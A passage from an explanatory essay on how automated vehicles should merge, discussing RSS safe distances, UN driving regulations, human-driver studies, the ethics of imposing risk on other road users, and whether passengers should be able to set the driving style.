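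A merge that keeps the RSS safe distance can still force the car behind to brake hard. With the first row's values, RSS forbids the assertive merge from the IDM example, in which the ego vehicle enters at matched speed, 12 metres ahead of the car behind. But if the ego vehicle enters from a standstill, RSS requires a gap of only 20.4 metres, and an IDM driver at that distance would brake at about 5.5 m/s². A designer who wants to prevent aggressive merges as well as crashes therefore needs a separate limit on how hard a merge makes other drivers brake.

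*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving. It treats the boundary between the two as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic. These systems can drive at up to 130 km/h, and some can change lanes. They must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. They must also obey the traffic rules of the country where they drive, so any national rule against obstructing traffic applies to them.

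For lane changes, the regulation defines an area in which another vehicle could matter, which extends behind the car to a "critical distance" that changes with the car's speed. It also defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid. This threshold refers to the automated car's own braking, not the braking it may impose on others.

The gap a planner requires behind its car depends on how hard it allows the following car to brake. In the IDM example, raising the braking limit from 2 to 4 m/s² reduces the required gap from about 31 metres to about 23 when the car enters from a standstill, but by only about 2 metres when the two cars' speeds match. The braking limit therefore matters most for a car that has already stopped.

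GlobalAutoRegs (2025) lists a proposal to restrict ordinary lane changes under the regulation to roads where the system can assess and handle an approaching vehicle's speed. The proposal concerns forecast quality as well as gap size, since a system that can't detect vehicles far enough behind it has to assume a fast car is coming.

A broader UN regulation, for fully driverless systems, addresses obstruction more directly. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Its supporters include China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States (UN News, 2026).

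The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

In April 2026 the UK proposed a change to the guidance on paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft, which concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the change would make clear that normal interaction is allowed even when other road users have to adapt their speed. Its examples are using an on-ramp, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at an unprotected turn.

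Under this interpretation, an automated car may merge in a way that makes another driver slow slightly, and it may also wait for a gap. The examples don't specify how long it can wait before it causes an unreasonable disruption. A requirement to match a competent driver could set a limit, but only if somebody measures how long competent drivers wait at similar places.

### Copying human drivers

If a planner copies human drivers, its designer doesn't have to choose every weight by hand, but still has to decide which drivers to copy and in which situations. In the recorded merges that Schwarting and colleagues studied, merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. A planner that learned one average style from all drivers would therefore merge more timidly than human drivers do.

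People also change their behaviour within seconds. In one of those merges, the driver in the target lane at first left too little room. About three seconds later, the driver dropped back to let the other car in, then closed up again. Zhao and colleagues found that drivers turning left behaved differently from drivers going straight on, and that people sometimes act competitively in order to coordinate. For example, holding a steady speed signals to the other driver to wait, which may resolve the encounter sooner than if both slow down.

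Human drivers are considerate too. When Sun and colleagues added the courtesy term to a model of recorded highway driving, the model's trajectories came significantly closer to the real ones. They suggest learning λ from such data if a car is meant to be as courteous as a human driver. A designer could also set λ higher, particularly for a car without passengers, since nobody on board loses time.

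Recordings show what people do, including the short following distances that RSS would forbid, but not whether the other drivers minded. In *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging Into Your Lane?*, Goto and Eder (2023) put 25 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, following another car at 4.4 m/s in dense traffic. A car in the next lane drew level, indicated and tried to merge in front of them. In most versions, it first braked in its own lane to open a safe distance from the car ahead. After each encounter, the participants rated their trust in the merging car from 0 to 10.

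The merging car's position and preparation varied, as did the length of the merging lane, which was 100 or 200 metres.

| What the merging car did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Braked at 0.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | more trust |
| Waited 3 seconds instead of 1 before braking gently | less trust |
| Prepared slowly, with gentle braking, in the short lane instead of the long one | less trust |
| Started close to the participant's car instead of the car ahead | more failed merges |

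Goto and Eder conclude that prompt, decisive action helps establish trust near the end of a lane. Their data show more directly that delay reduces trust. The quicker manoeuvres, which used hard braking or none, got similar trust ratings in the short and longer lanes, while trust in the gentle, slow ones fell in the short lane. The results didn't support the researchers' expectation that people would tolerate hard braking more when the lane was about to end.

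The study is small, and most participants had learned to drive in or around the UK. The simulator, at 16 km/h, also removed the physical danger. Still, the results suggest that a planner shouldn't treat gentleness and promptness as opposites, because a car can achieve both by dropping back smoothly as soon as it has indicated, instead of hesitating and then braking hard.

### Who may impose risk on whom?

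Suppose a merge has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring the driver behind, and saves the ego vehicle's passenger and the people queued on the ramp a total of 300 seconds. If everyone's time and safety are counted, the merge is worthwhile unless avoiding an injury is worth more than 30 million seconds, or just under a year, of one person's time.

One objection is that the total doesn't reflect who gains and who loses. The driver behind has priority, takes on the risk and gets nothing in return. Many people think that saving several strangers a minute each can't justify endangering someone who hasn't agreed to it, even if the total is positive.

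A defender of the merge can reply that drivers trade places, since someone in the main lane today will be on a ramp tomorrow and need others to make room. If everyone imposes similar small risks and benefits from the same practice, each person may be better off than if nobody ever merged into a short gap. This reply is much weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, who face a lot of danger from cars but pose little to them. It is also weak if automated cars merge into short gaps more often than they make room for others.

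Waiting also involves a trade-off, because it passes delay and some danger to the people behind. Krügel and Uhl (2024) make this point about everyday traffic in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, arguing that cars constantly redistribute risk and "hitting the brakes" is no neutral default. In their representative survey in Germany, people used interactive pictures of traffic situations to choose how an automated car should drive. Their choices differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

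That is evidence against programming a car to protect its passengers regardless of the harm to others. It doesn't show that people would accept the same risk in a real car, where a wrong choice could hurt them. Even if some people are willing to accept risk for others, that doesn't justify programming a car to impose it on someone who was never asked.

A designer can take both sides of the dispute into account by capping the risk that a manoeuvre imposes on any one person, then minimising everyone's total cost below the cap. The cap prevents the planner from imposing a high risk on the driver behind to benefit a long queue, while minimising the total cost ensures that the ego vehicle still considers the queue when it can merge safely. If the cap is too low, however, the ego vehicle never merges in dense traffic, as with the strictest RSS values.

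### Should passengers choose the style?

Passengers have different tastes and different reasons to hurry. Tesla already offers drivers a choice of profiles, and researchers can train one policy to follow a range of reward weights. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also let a person ask for a driving style in ordinary language. They recorded thirty drivers in twenty simulated scenarios and trained a model to imitate each driver's habits and respond to remarks such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work".

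During training, a language model turns each instruction into reward weights and thresholds. An aggressive instruction raises the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency. The instruction also sets the smallest time to collision that earns the safety reward, so a passenger's mood can affect how far the car learns to stay from other people.

There is a good case for letting passengers decide how quickly the car accelerates, how sharply it corners, and whether it waits for an easier gap, because they are the ones who feel the discomfort and lose the time. A nervous passenger might reasonably prefer a wait that a commuter would find far too long, although a long wait also delays the cars behind.

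The case is much weaker for settings that change the danger to others, because the driver behind has no say in them. If cars with impatient passengers could use shorter safety distances, those passengers would save time by putting strangers at greater risk. Competition makes this worse, because a company could attract customers with a more assertive setting while other road users bore part of the added risk.

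If the limits on the risk and braking a car can impose on others are fixed, a passenger who says "I'm late for work" could still get quicker acceleration and an earlier lane change. The driver behind would have the same protection as from any other automated car.
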